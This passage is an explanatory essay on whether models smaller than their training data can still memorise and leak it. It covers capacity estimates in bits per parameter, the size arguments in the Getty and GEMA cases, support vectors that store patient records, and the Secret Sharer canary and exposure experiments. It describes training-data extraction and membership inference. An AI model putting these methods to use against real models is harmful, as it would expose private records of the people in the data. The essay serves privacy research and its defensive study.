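# Does a model that is smaller than its training data still leak it? Model size, memorisation and information leakage

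## The argument from size, and the terms it needs

Machine-learning models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, usually take up far less space than their training data. According to the argument from size, a model therefore cannot have memorised that data, and so cannot leak it. Companies, lawyers and campaigners use versions of this argument in copyright disputes. The same argument can easily be made about privacy, where the data may be medical notes or private e-mails instead of photographs and songs.

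A model is often far smaller than its training data. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, an expert witness, Professor Brox, compared the model file (3.44 gigabytes) with one of the datasets used to train it (about 220 terabytes). The dataset is some 64,000 times larger. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice accepted his conclusion that it is "impossible to store all training images in the weights". Whether that protects any particular image depends on what one means by storing and by leaking.

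### Models, bits and compression

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for calculating with them. The numbers start out random. Training feeds the model data in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. For a language model, the data is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every possible next token. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" as the most likely next token. Stable Diffusion also consists of weights, but it is trained to predict the random noise that its developers have added to a picture.

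Loss is the score that training drives down. For a language model it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next, and the natural unit for it is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten such answers single out one possibility among 1,024, so an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten bits, and in general an event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. (Eight bits make a byte, the unit of file sizes.)

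Add that quantity up over a whole text and the result is the length to which the model can compress it:

$$L=-\log_2 p(t_1)-\log_2 p(t_2\mid t_1)-\log_2 p(t_3\mid t_1 t_2)-\cdots$$

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given".

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives this sum as the approximate code length under arithmetic coding, which uses a model's probabilities to encode text as a file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate the method by encoding the four letters AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It divides that interval among the possible second letters in proportion to their probabilities, and the letter I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval,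 whose width is always the product of the probabilities so far (0.27 after two letters). The coder then writes a binary number that identifies the final interval. A wide interval needs few digits, so text that is more probable under the model gets a shorter code. A reader with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

Training a language model to predict is therefore the same as training it to compress. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the ordinary compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3%. But decompressing the text also requires the model, which takes up another 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With the model included, the total came to 1,408.9% of the original size.

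A model may compress a text to a short code because the text was in its training data, or only because it has learned the general patterns of such texts. The length of the code doesn't show which. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, while the image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%. Chinchilla can hardly have memorised the photographs.

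### Memorisation and leakage

Generalisation is what a model has learned about the process that produced its data, and it applies equally to records the model never saw. Memorisation is any further information the model holds about particular training records. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with an arithmetic problem in *How much do language models memorize?*. The training data contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer, which carries about 103 bits of information for someone who can only guess the digits at random. A model that answers correctly need not have memorised anything, because a model that can do the arithmetic can produce the answer without having seen it in training.

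Their measure puts a number on this. Take a reference model that stands for the general patterns, and count the bits a record *x* costs under it. Then count again, letting the coder use either the reference model or the trained one, whichever gives the record the higher probability. The saving is the memorised part:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

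For the sum, a reference model that can do arithmetic already pays almost nothing, so the saving is close to zero.

Another line in the training data might read, "The key-safe code at 14 Alder Row is 481592." No rule produces those digits. A reference model can predict that the code has six digits, which is generalisation, but that leaves a million possible codes, so encoding the right one takes 19.9 bits. If the trained model gives the right code a probability of one in four, encoding it takes only 2 bits, and the model has memorised nearly 18 bits. Anyone who types the start of the sentence and asks for the rest a few times will probably get the code. Getting a model to output a memorised record word for word, or nearly so, is called extraction.

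Suppose instead that the probability is one in a thousand. The model has then memorised about 10 bits, and a handful of attempts at extraction will almost certainly fail. But someone who already has the line can see that the model gives 481592 a probability a thousand times higher than an arbitrary code should get, and can conclude that the line was in the training data. This is called membership inference. Leakage is the broader term for any gain in what an outsider can learn about particular training records from access to the model. For example, a burglar who can use the model to narrow a million possible codes to the thousand most likely has learned a good deal without extracting anything.

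Writers on copyright tend to use a stricter definition of memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann count a record as memorised only if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by whatever means. The ten-bit case doesn't meet this definition, which is reasonable for copyright but too lenient for key safes. Output alone can also wrongly suggest memorisation. Morris and colleagues point out that a model told to repeat "cat" a thousand times can produce that long string without having memorised it.

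A model's ability to generalise is not evidence that it has not memorised its training data. Infinite Faculty's blog essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how, about a decade ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues puzzled theorists by showing that image classifiers that did well on new pictures could also memorise entirely random labels.

### The argument in premises

With *C* for a model's capacity, the largest number of bits about its training data that a model of its design can store, the argument goes like this:

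1. A model can store at most *C* bits.
2. Its training data contains more than *C* bits.
3. So the model cannot store all of the data.
4. A model cannot leak what it does not store.
5. So the model does not leak the data.

Premise 1 holds because a file of *C* bits can be in at most 2^*C* states, so it can distinguish at most 2^*C* different datasets. How far capacity falls below the size of the file has to be measured, and the next section covers this. Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for the GPT-style models they trained, although each parameter took up 16 bits.

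Premise 2 usually holds for a large model trained on a good part of the internet, but file sizes exaggerate the margin. If a gigabyte of Wikipedia shrinks to an eleventh of its size once a model supplies the general patterns, then most of that gigabyte was not information specific to Wikipedia's articles. Developers also often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small specialised collection, and the premise can then be plainly false. For example, five megabytes of customer e-mails come to 40 million bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters has room for almost 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter.

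When both premises hold, line 3 follows, and it is the main point the argument gets right. A model thousands of times smaller than its training data is not a full copy of that data, even a compressed one.

The argument goes wrong after line 3, because a model that cannot store all of its training images may still store some of them. The dataset in the Getty case has more than five billion images, which average about 44 kilobytes each. At that size, a 3.44-gigabyte file could hold about 78,000 complete images. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate of what Stable Diffusion stores, because a model that used its weights in that way could generate nothing else. Still, one per cent of the file could hold nearly 800 images, which the arithmetic against storing five billion does not rule out. An early experiment with a made-up secret, described after the measurements of capacity, showed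 that a model can store part of its training data even when it cannot store all of it.

Premise 4 is true if "store" includes keeping any information about a record. But line 3 rules out only storing the whole dataset, so line 5 follows only if the reader treats these two meanings as the same. A model can also leak information without revealing a whole record. If every patient in the training data had the same disease, learning that a given patient's file was in the data can be damaging. The later sections on membership inference and on recovering text and images describe attacks on models that test line 5 directly.

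### Who makes the argument

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the argument from size in 2023, when a group of artists sued over Stable Diffusion and described the model as a compressed store of their pictures. The EFF calculated that a four-gigabyte model trained on more than five billion images has "less than one byte of information per image", while even a tiny image file has thousands of bytes. It set aside the question of whether the model stored *any* of the images, and conceded that something close to a training image might be recoverable if the image appeared many times in the data.

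AI companies more often make a related argument, about what kind of thing a model holds rather than how much. In a January 2024 filing, which Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, Anthropic told an American court that models like its Claude analyse tokens to find "statistical correlations" among features of the texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this description but deny that it settles anything, because detailed enough correlations can describe one particular training example perfectly. For example, it is a statistical correlation that "481592" follows "14 Alder Row".

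OpenAI made a similar argument in Munich against GEMA, a German music-rights society, saying that its models' parameters reflect what they learned from the entire training set. The court considered this irrelevant because it had found the disputed lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models", according to the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that a simple request for the chorus of the song "Atemlos" helped lead the court to that finding.

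The Munich ruling came a week after the one in London. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) presents the two as opposite answers to the question of whether a model contains copies of its training data. But the courts had different evidence before them. GEMA had lyrics to show, whereas Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its pictures, and the High Court of Justice saw no evidence that the model had memorised one. The experts in the London case nonetheless agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it trained on. The English judgment therefore supports line 3 and lends little weight to line 5. Appeals are pending in both countries, according to two Hogan Lovells case summaries, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* and *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

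### The average version

The EFF's division of bytes by images suggests a stronger argument, meant to establish "none" rather than only "not all". If the capacity *C* divided by the number of records *N* is a small fraction of a bit, the argument goes, then no single record can be at risk, because even a six-digit code needs twenty bits.

The argument from size looks very strong for language models. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store an average of about an eighth of a bit per 64-token passage.

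But the average limits only the total number of memorised bits, not how they are distributed across records. Morris and colleagues prove that, for records drawn independently, this total cannot exceed the information in the model. So at most *C*/*b* records can have *b* or more memorised bits each, and this is the only guarantee that follows from size alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, with *b* at 1,000, the limit is 28.8 million passages. An average of an eighth of a bit per passage is compatible with the model memorising 1,000 bits of each of that many passages and nothing of the rest.

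The average version therefore also needs the premise that training divides the model's capacity roughly evenly among the training examples. The technical primer that both sides agreed on in the Getty case gives this some support. It explains that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights, because it competes with the other images in the batch, and that training progresses most efficiently where many images agree. This is probably right for a typical image. Morris and colleagues likewise conclude that most modern language models have trained on too much data for reliable membership inference, but their conclusion is about "the average datapoint".

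The same primer adds that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images, chiefly those that occur many times or fit badly with the rest. Finding out which records are memorised, and how much room they take, requires experiments on the records themselves, which the section on which training records get memorised covers. If memorisation is spread very unevenly across records, a smaller *C* may not make the most exposed ones any safer. The sections on shrinking a trained model and on choosing a model's size examine that possibility. Differential privacy, covered near the end, limits the influence of each single record, which a limit on the total cannot do.

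## How much a model of a given size can store

The first two premises of the argument need a value for *C*. The size of the model file sets an upper limit. Developers commonly store weights at half precision, which takes 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and cannot hold more than 128 billion bits of information.

Capacity is lower than this ceiling because weights have to perform calculations as well as store information. Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Training also starts from random numbers and adjusts them in rough steps, so the last digits of a weight are mostly noise. How far capacity falls below the ceiling depends on the design of the network and how well training uses it.

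### Two bits per weight in a perceptron

The oldest answer concerns the perceptron, a single unit that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes or no according to whether the total is above zero. Take some points, label each yes or no by tossing a coin, and ask whether any setting of the weights gets every label right. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the limit at two random patterns per weight. His counting theorem of 1965 gives the share of all possible labellings of *p* points that a perceptron with *N* weights can fit, provided the points have no special alignment:

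$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

A perceptron with *N* weights can fit exactly half of the possible labellings of 2*N* points. The share falls sharply around that number of points. Under the large-*N* approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, but only about 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100.

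A coin-toss label carries one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988 using methods from statistical physics. She calculated how many patterns it takes before the region of weight settings that fit them all shrinks to nothing. Both derivations use real-number weights with unlimited digits, which could store infinite information, but the capacity is still 2 bits per weight because a perceptron cannot use the extra digits.

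### Fewer weights than records

In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that for any *N* points at least some minimum distance apart, a deep network with roughly √*N* weights can reproduce their labels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. (A ReLU network is a stack of layers whose units replace any negative total with zero.) By that count, a million records need something like a thousand weights. Taken at face value, the theorem seems to rule out any limit based on size.

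The proof constructs the network explicitly. The first layers project every point onto a line and stretch the line until neighbouring points are at least two units apart, so that a whole number is enough to identify each point. The construction then sorts the points along the line, divides them into roughly √*N* groups of roughly √*N* points, and encodes each group as two very large whole numbers. The first number joins the digits of the points' positions in sequence, and the second does the same for their labels. The network stores these numbers as weights. For each input, it selects the two numbers for the input's group, extracts digits from the first until it finds a matching position, and reads the label from the same place in the second.

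So each of the thousand weights is about a thousand bits long. Together they come to a million bits, one per label, which is no better than a plain list. Vardi and colleagues also prove that no other construction can escape this. A network with fewer weights than points has to make up the difference in the length of each weight:

$$N^{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{weights}\;\times\;N^{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits per weight}\;=\;N\ \text{bits},\qquad 0\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$$

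At 16 bits per weight, a million coin-toss labels take at least 62,500 weights, however ingenious the arrangement.

Nobody trains networks of this kind, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could ever find one. But the network in the proof contains an entry for every training record, with about a thousand times fewer weights than records. An argument that a model is too small to memorise its data therefore can't rest on comparing the number of weights with the number of records. It also has to account for how many bits each weight can usefully carry.

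### Measuring capacity with random strings

For networks as people actually train them, that number has to come from experiment. To separate memorisation from generalisation, Morris and colleagues use mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another. Let *X* be the dataset, Θ̂ the trained model and Θ the true process behind the data. What they call unintended memorisation is the saving that Θ̂ still brings to someone who already knows Θ:

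$$\text{mem}_U=I(X;\hat\Theta\mid\Theta)=H(X\mid\Theta)-H(X\mid\Theta,\hat\Theta)$$

Here *H* is the number of bits needed to describe *X*, given whatever follows the bar. The previous section's formula for a single record puts this definition into practice by using a reference model in place of Θ. On real text, the reference model is always an imperfect substitute. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on data that contains nothing to generalise from.

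The researchers made each record by drawing 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, with every token equally likely. Each token carries 11 bits, so each record carries exactly 704, and no record helps predict another. They trained a GPT-style model from scratch on a set of these records for a million steps, then added up the lengths to which the trained model could compress them. The model must have stored the difference between that total and the original 704 bits per record. They repeated the experiment with more records and with models of other sizes.

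A model trained on a small set of strings stores all of them, so the number of stored bits grows in step with the data until it levels off at the model's capacity. Across the models tested, capacity rose with size at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, or some 5,100 strings. It can learn a set of 4,000 strings in full, but if it is trained on 20,000, it still stores 3.6 million bits, an average of 180 per string.

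Numerical precision made very little difference to capacity. Models trained at half precision stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained at full precision, with 32 bits for each weight, stored 3.83, so doubling the file size increased storage by only 9%. For trained networks, the number of weights is therefore a fairly good guide to capacity and file size is a poor one, which is nearly the reverse of the square-root theorem.

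The figure of 3.6 is a lower bound, because it measures how much the models stored under one training procedure, and other settings of the same weights might hold more. The models in the random-string experiments had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. The version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference gives the same figure under a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?*

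Another group, Tan, Du and Feng (2026), repeated the measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, training all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters on random strings of the same kind. The model held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, by which point doubling the training time was adding only 2 to 4%. This fits the earlier full-precision figure and suggests that the true limit for such models is not far above 4 bits per parameter.

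Their main subject was the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model and often share as a separate file. Adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and position in the network. That is less than a full model holds, but premise 2 tends to fail for adapters. An adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, had 550,000 weights and stored 2.53 bits in each, or 1.4 million bits in total. That equals the information in about 40,000 random ten-digit phone numbers, which is more than many companies would put into a fine-tuning set.

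How much of its capacity a model uses can depend on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues also taught the same adapter three-digit addition, either by showing it the answers or by using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that only rewards the model's own attempts. At equal accuracy, the adapter that had seen the answers held about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the one trained with GRPO.

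### Counting facts instead of strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of random strings. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a name, a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work, and generated short biographies of them in ordinary English. Because they drew the attributes at random, they knew how much information the biographies contained. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits.

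A trained model rarely stores every fact perfectly, so they needed a way to count partly learned facts. They proved a lower bound on the number of bits a model must contain, given its loss on the names and attribute values. The bound leaves out the loss on the rest of the wording, because a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" doesn't count as knowledge about the person.

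With enough training, the best models at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made no difference. A dataset of ten million people contains about 516 million bits, including the names, and according to Allen-Zhu and Li's results, a model with about 290 million parameters is large enough to learn it almost perfectly. They kept the two-bit figure in the version published at ICLR in 2025.

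"Enough training" meant that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, though usually in different words. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. Worthless text reduced capacity far more. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the capacity left for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, or by only a factor of 2 if every useful passage began with a marker of its source, similar to a web address. A figure for bits per parameter therefore describes storage under very favourable conditions, and most lines in a web-scale training set are repeated far fewer than 1,000 times.

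Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training had almost no effect on the stored knowledge, so almost none of it depended on half of the file's bits. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, capacity depended mainly on the total number of parameters. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total.

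### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter comes from what each team counted. Morris and colleagues count every bit of every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although the model also uses weights to store the phrasing around them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored slightly less when each person had a single fixed biography, which they attributed to capacity wasted on memorising sentence structure. The facts they count are also more useful than recitation, since the model can answer a question such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" after a little further training.

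The phrasing cannot explain the whole gap, though. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random triples in the form (Paris, capital of, France), with no surrounding prose, and still found about two bits. They counted a dataset as stored only if the model got every fact right. Morris and colleagues took the highest total that a model reached on any amount of data, and gave partial credit for a string whose code had shrunk from 704 bits to 400. The stricter test probably accounts for some of the difference.

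Basareh and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the idea that models store a fixed number of bits per parameter. For each of 11 dataset sizes, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) that could learn every fact. They tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier teams had, and trained models on each fact up to 40,000 times. The width required grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, 4,617 weights in the body of the network were enough.

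However, those weights cannot hold all the facts. With 16,640 possible objects, each fact carries 14 bits, so the facts total 700,000 bits. That is about 150 bits for each of the 4,617 weights, and a weight has at most 32 bits. The rest must sit in the embedding table, which holds a row of trained numbers for every word in the vocabulary. In these experiments every new person or place was a new word, so the table grew with the data until it contained 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest sizes, with signs of levelling off. This apparent exception is therefore among the better confirmations of the two-bit rule.

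The lowest recent figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), which applied the random-data method to small transformers that had to learn one random label for each short input. Each example carried about 7 bits at a single position, whereas each random string in the original experiments carried 704 bits over 64 positions. The training procedure also differed. None of these figures should be treated as a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is a sensible rule of thumb for a well-trained language model.

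The argument from size, however, requires an upper limit on *C*, and these experiments show only that a model can store at least a certain amount. The only proven upper limit is the size of the model file, at 16 bits per weight, which is about four times the highest measurement. Anyone claiming that a fine-tuned model had no room for particular records should therefore use 16 bits per weight in the calculation.

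### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

For large models trained on the web, the choice of figure hardly matters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters can store

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6=28.8\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}=3.6\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. At 2 bits per parameter it is 0.001, and at the full 16 bits it is still less than 0.01. (Morris and colleagues put a corpus of this length at 7 terabytes on disk. That would be less than half a byte per token, when a token of English usually takes about four, so the token count is the safer starting point.)

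A fair test of premise 2 compares the model's capacity with the information left in the data after accounting for general patterns. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, which leaves nearly 3 bits for a four-byte token. If web text is similar, 15 trillion tokens contain over 40 trillion bits of such information, around 1,500 times what the model can store. Repeated pages reduce the total, but hardly by a factor of a thousand, so premise 2 holds here by a wide margin.

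In absolute terms, 3.6 gigabytes is still a lot of text. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, by the count that Allen-Zhu and Li cite. That is about 6 billion tokens, which at 3 bits each come to 18 billion bits, or 2.25 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore has room for the specific content of the encyclopaedia, word for word, if it stores nothing more and the general patterns of English come from elsewhere, but no real model uses its capacity this way.

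Nobody has filled a model of this size with random strings to find its plateau, but indirect evidence suggests that storage keeps growing with size in the models people use. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checked how often they predicted the next word correctly. Across 19 open-weight models, a single score based on these results tracked the number of parameters closely enough (R² = 0.95) for him to estimate minimum sizes for commercial models whose makers keep the number secret. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the score doesn't measure memorisation alone. He therefore included a second version of each score that subtracts the model's accuracy on obscure texts.

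### When the data outgrow the model

A model that has reached its capacity can still lower its loss on real text, which it could not do on random strings. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web pages after removing every duplicate, using a strong model trained on the full range of such text as the reference. With small training sets, the models again memorised almost everything. Once the data carried more bits than the model could hold, memorisation per record fell and the models began to do better on text they had not seen.

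Error on unseen text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, peaked near the point where the two matched, and then fell. Theorists call this pattern, in which test error falls, rises and falls again, double descent. They had usually located the peak by comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples. Measuring the model's capacity and the training set in bits puts the peak close to the point where the model is full. Morris and colleagues suggest that error falls after the peak because a model that can no longer hold its records one by one can save room only by storing general patterns that several of them share.

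This supports the argument from size for the typical record. A model with 1,900 tokens per parameter is far beyond the peak, so its low loss must come almost entirely from generalisation. The same experiments also produced scaling laws for membership inference, which the section on that attack covers.

Models do not always fill up first and generalise afterwards. The first version of the paper linked the turning point to grokking, in which a model fits its training data perfectly long before it does well on other data. The abstract of the ICML version does not use the word. Song and Ye studied grokking directly, in small transformers that learned to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a prime as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113, the training set contains 6,328 division problems, half of all those possible. Memorising the answers as if they were random would take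 about 43,000 bits, so by Song and Ye's estimate a model with 55,000 parameters has just enough room.

If models generalised only for want of space, any model comfortably above the matching size should have memorised first. For a stretch of sizes above it, this did not happen: the models learned to divide at once, with capacity to spare. Song and Ye explain this as a race. They timed how quickly a model of each size could memorise an equal amount of random data, and found that the time depended on the fraction *f* of its capacity that the data would fill:

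$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx12.07\,e^{11.1f}\ \text{passes through the data}$$

A model that needs a tenth of its capacity to memorise its training data takes about 37 passes over the data to do so, and one that needs half takes about 3,100. If the model can learn the general rule faster than it can memorise, it learns the rule first; otherwise it memorises first and learns the rule later, if at all. In these experiments, the point at which the two speeds were equal was a better guide to the start of grokking than the point at which capacity matched the data, although it was also somewhat off.

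A model's capacity limits how much it can memorise but doesn't determine what it memorises. Even a model large enough to store its whole training set may have learned mostly general rules, if learning them lowered the loss faster.

### Models that contain their training records

Most of the models discussed so far blend the influence of many records in their weights, so finding out what they store takes an experiment. The exception is the network in the square-root proof, whose weights were a lookup table. Some methods in everyday use keep their training records openly.

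A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records instead of learning weights, and it labels a new case by a vote among the most similar records. In its plain form it is as large as its training data, so the argument that a model is too small to contain its data does not apply. The condensed nearest-neighbour rule, which Peter Hart published in 1968, shrinks the classifier by keeping only enough records to classify all the others correctly. The result can be a small fraction of the size of the original dataset, but it still consists entirely of original records.

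Support vector machines are a less obvious case. They separate two classes of records with a boundary placed as far as possible from both, and only the records that lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect where it goes. These are the support vectors. To classify a new record *x*, the model compares it with each of them:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i\in\text{SV}}\alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)$$

*K* measures how similar two records are, *y*ᵢ is the label of training record *x*ᵢ (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its learned importance, and *b* is a constant. The sign of the result gives the class. With a linear *K*, a developer can combine the support vectors into one list of weights and discard the records. With the curved boundaries that make the method popular, the model needs the *x*ᵢ every time it runs. The widely used Python library scikit-learn saves them in the model as `support_vectors_`.

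Suppose a hospital trains such a model on 100,000 patients, with 50 measurements for each, and 400 of the patients become support vectors. The model file is then about 250 times smaller than the data. Dividing its contents by the number of patients, as the EFF divided bytes by images, gives a fifth of one measurement per patient. But anyone who opens the file can read all 50 measurements for each of the 400 patients. These will be the borderline and unusual cases, because the method chooses those as support vectors.

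## Why a model too small for its data can still hold a secret

Unlike a support vector machine, a language model can run without keeping any of its training records, so one might expect a model too small to hold its data to learn general patterns and drop the details. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a security conference in 2019) tested this with a single made-up secret.

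They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about 5 megabytes of financial news. They then trained a small LSTM on this text. An LSTM is a recurrent network, commonly used for language before transformers, and this one had about 600,000 weights. It reads text one character at a time and predicts the next. In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, a plain-language account of the work, Carlini (2019) accepts the main point of the argument from size, that a model smaller than its dataset "couldn't possibly memorize all of the training data".

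The researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out text reached its lowest point. Then they typed "My social security number is 078-" and repeatedly added the network's most probable next character, which produced the rest of the number. When they repeated the experiment, the first two to four digits were always enough to recover the rest. Even with two digits given, a blind guess at the remaining seven has a one in ten million chance of being right.

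### Thirty bits in three million

A random decimal digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, so a nine-digit social security number takes about 30 bits to store and a sixteen-digit card number about 53.

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much networks of this family can store, by training them to attach random labels to random inputs. They found between 3 and 6 bits per weight, and about 5 on average. For 600,000 weights that gives

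$$600{,}000\times5=3{,}000{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

A social security number takes up a hundred-thousandth of this, and a card number about one part in 56,000.

Even after ordinary compression, the news text came to 1.7 megabytes, or 13.6 million bits. That is more than four times what the network could store, so line 3 of the argument holds here. But the secret number would still have needed 30 bits if the corpus had been a thousand times longer.

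The argument also fails when it is based on average capacity. Three million bits spread over five million characters is 0.6 bits per character, or about 4 bits for seven digits, but the seven digits that the network completed carry 23 bits. Training had therefore not spread the capacity evenly. This may be because general patterns of English make most characters in a news story fairly easy to predict, while each digit of a random number still takes more than three bits to encode until the network stores it.

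### Exposure

Completing a number from its first digits is a crude test, because it misses secrets that a model has only partly memorised. Carlini and colleagues therefore devised a score. They start from a canary, a made-up record with a fixed part, such as "The random number is", and a random part drawn from a set 𝓡 of equally likely possibilities. They insert one canary into the training data, train the model, and sort all the possible canaries from most to least probable under the model. The position of the inserted canary in that list is its rank, and

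$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

With nine random digits there are a billion possible canaries, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9.

| Rank among a billion | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Suppose the canary has rank 1,000. Someone who tries numbers in the model's order reaches it on the thousandth attempt, while blind guessing takes 500 million attempts on average. The model's ranking therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 500,000, or 2^18.9. Exposure is one bit higher because its formula omits a constant for simplicity. A canary that was not in the training data is equally likely to have any rank, so its median exposure is 1.

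In one run the inserted canary was 281265017, and the researchers scored all one billion candidates. The canary ranked first, with a code length of 14.63 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and had a code length of 18.56 bits, which makes it about fifteen times less probable.

A code of 14.63 bits corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 25,000, so this network would seldom have produced the sentence when generating text freely. Picking the most probable character each time would not have found the number from the words alone either, because the most probable first digit was 0. But when given the first four digits, "2812", the network supplied the rest, "65017". The code was at least 15 bits shorter than the 29.9 bits of a blind guess, which was enough to rank the canary ahead of every other number of its length.

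Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so the researchers usually scored a sample, fitted a lopsided bell curve to the code lengths, and calculated the share of the curve below the canary's code length. An exposure estimated this way can exceed 29.9, which happens when the canary's code length is so short that a billion random candidates would probably not include a shorter one.

To find out what a high exposure score means in practice, they trained many networks to the same test accuracy, with canaries drawn from about 2³⁰ possibilities, and tried to extract each canary. They always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The change should come roughly there, because at an estimated exposure of *e*, a random candidate ranks above the canary with probability 2^−*e*. The expected number of candidates ranked above the canary is therefore 2^(30−*e*),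 which is a half at 31 and an eighth at 33.

The extraction search builds candidates digit by digit, always extending the most probable partial number so far. It needed about 100,000 queries to find a fully memorised nine-digit canary, instead of the billion needed to try every number. Scoring every sixteen-digit card number would have taken about 4,100 years on one graphics processor, but according to Carlini the search finds one with tens of thousands of queries.

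A member of the public may be unable to run this search, because it requires the model's probabilities, which many services do not reveal, and knowledge of the secret's format and the words around it. Carlini and colleagues call the method ill-suited to real attacks. They built it to check that an attacker could, in principle, extract a secret with high exposure.

### Was the network really too small?

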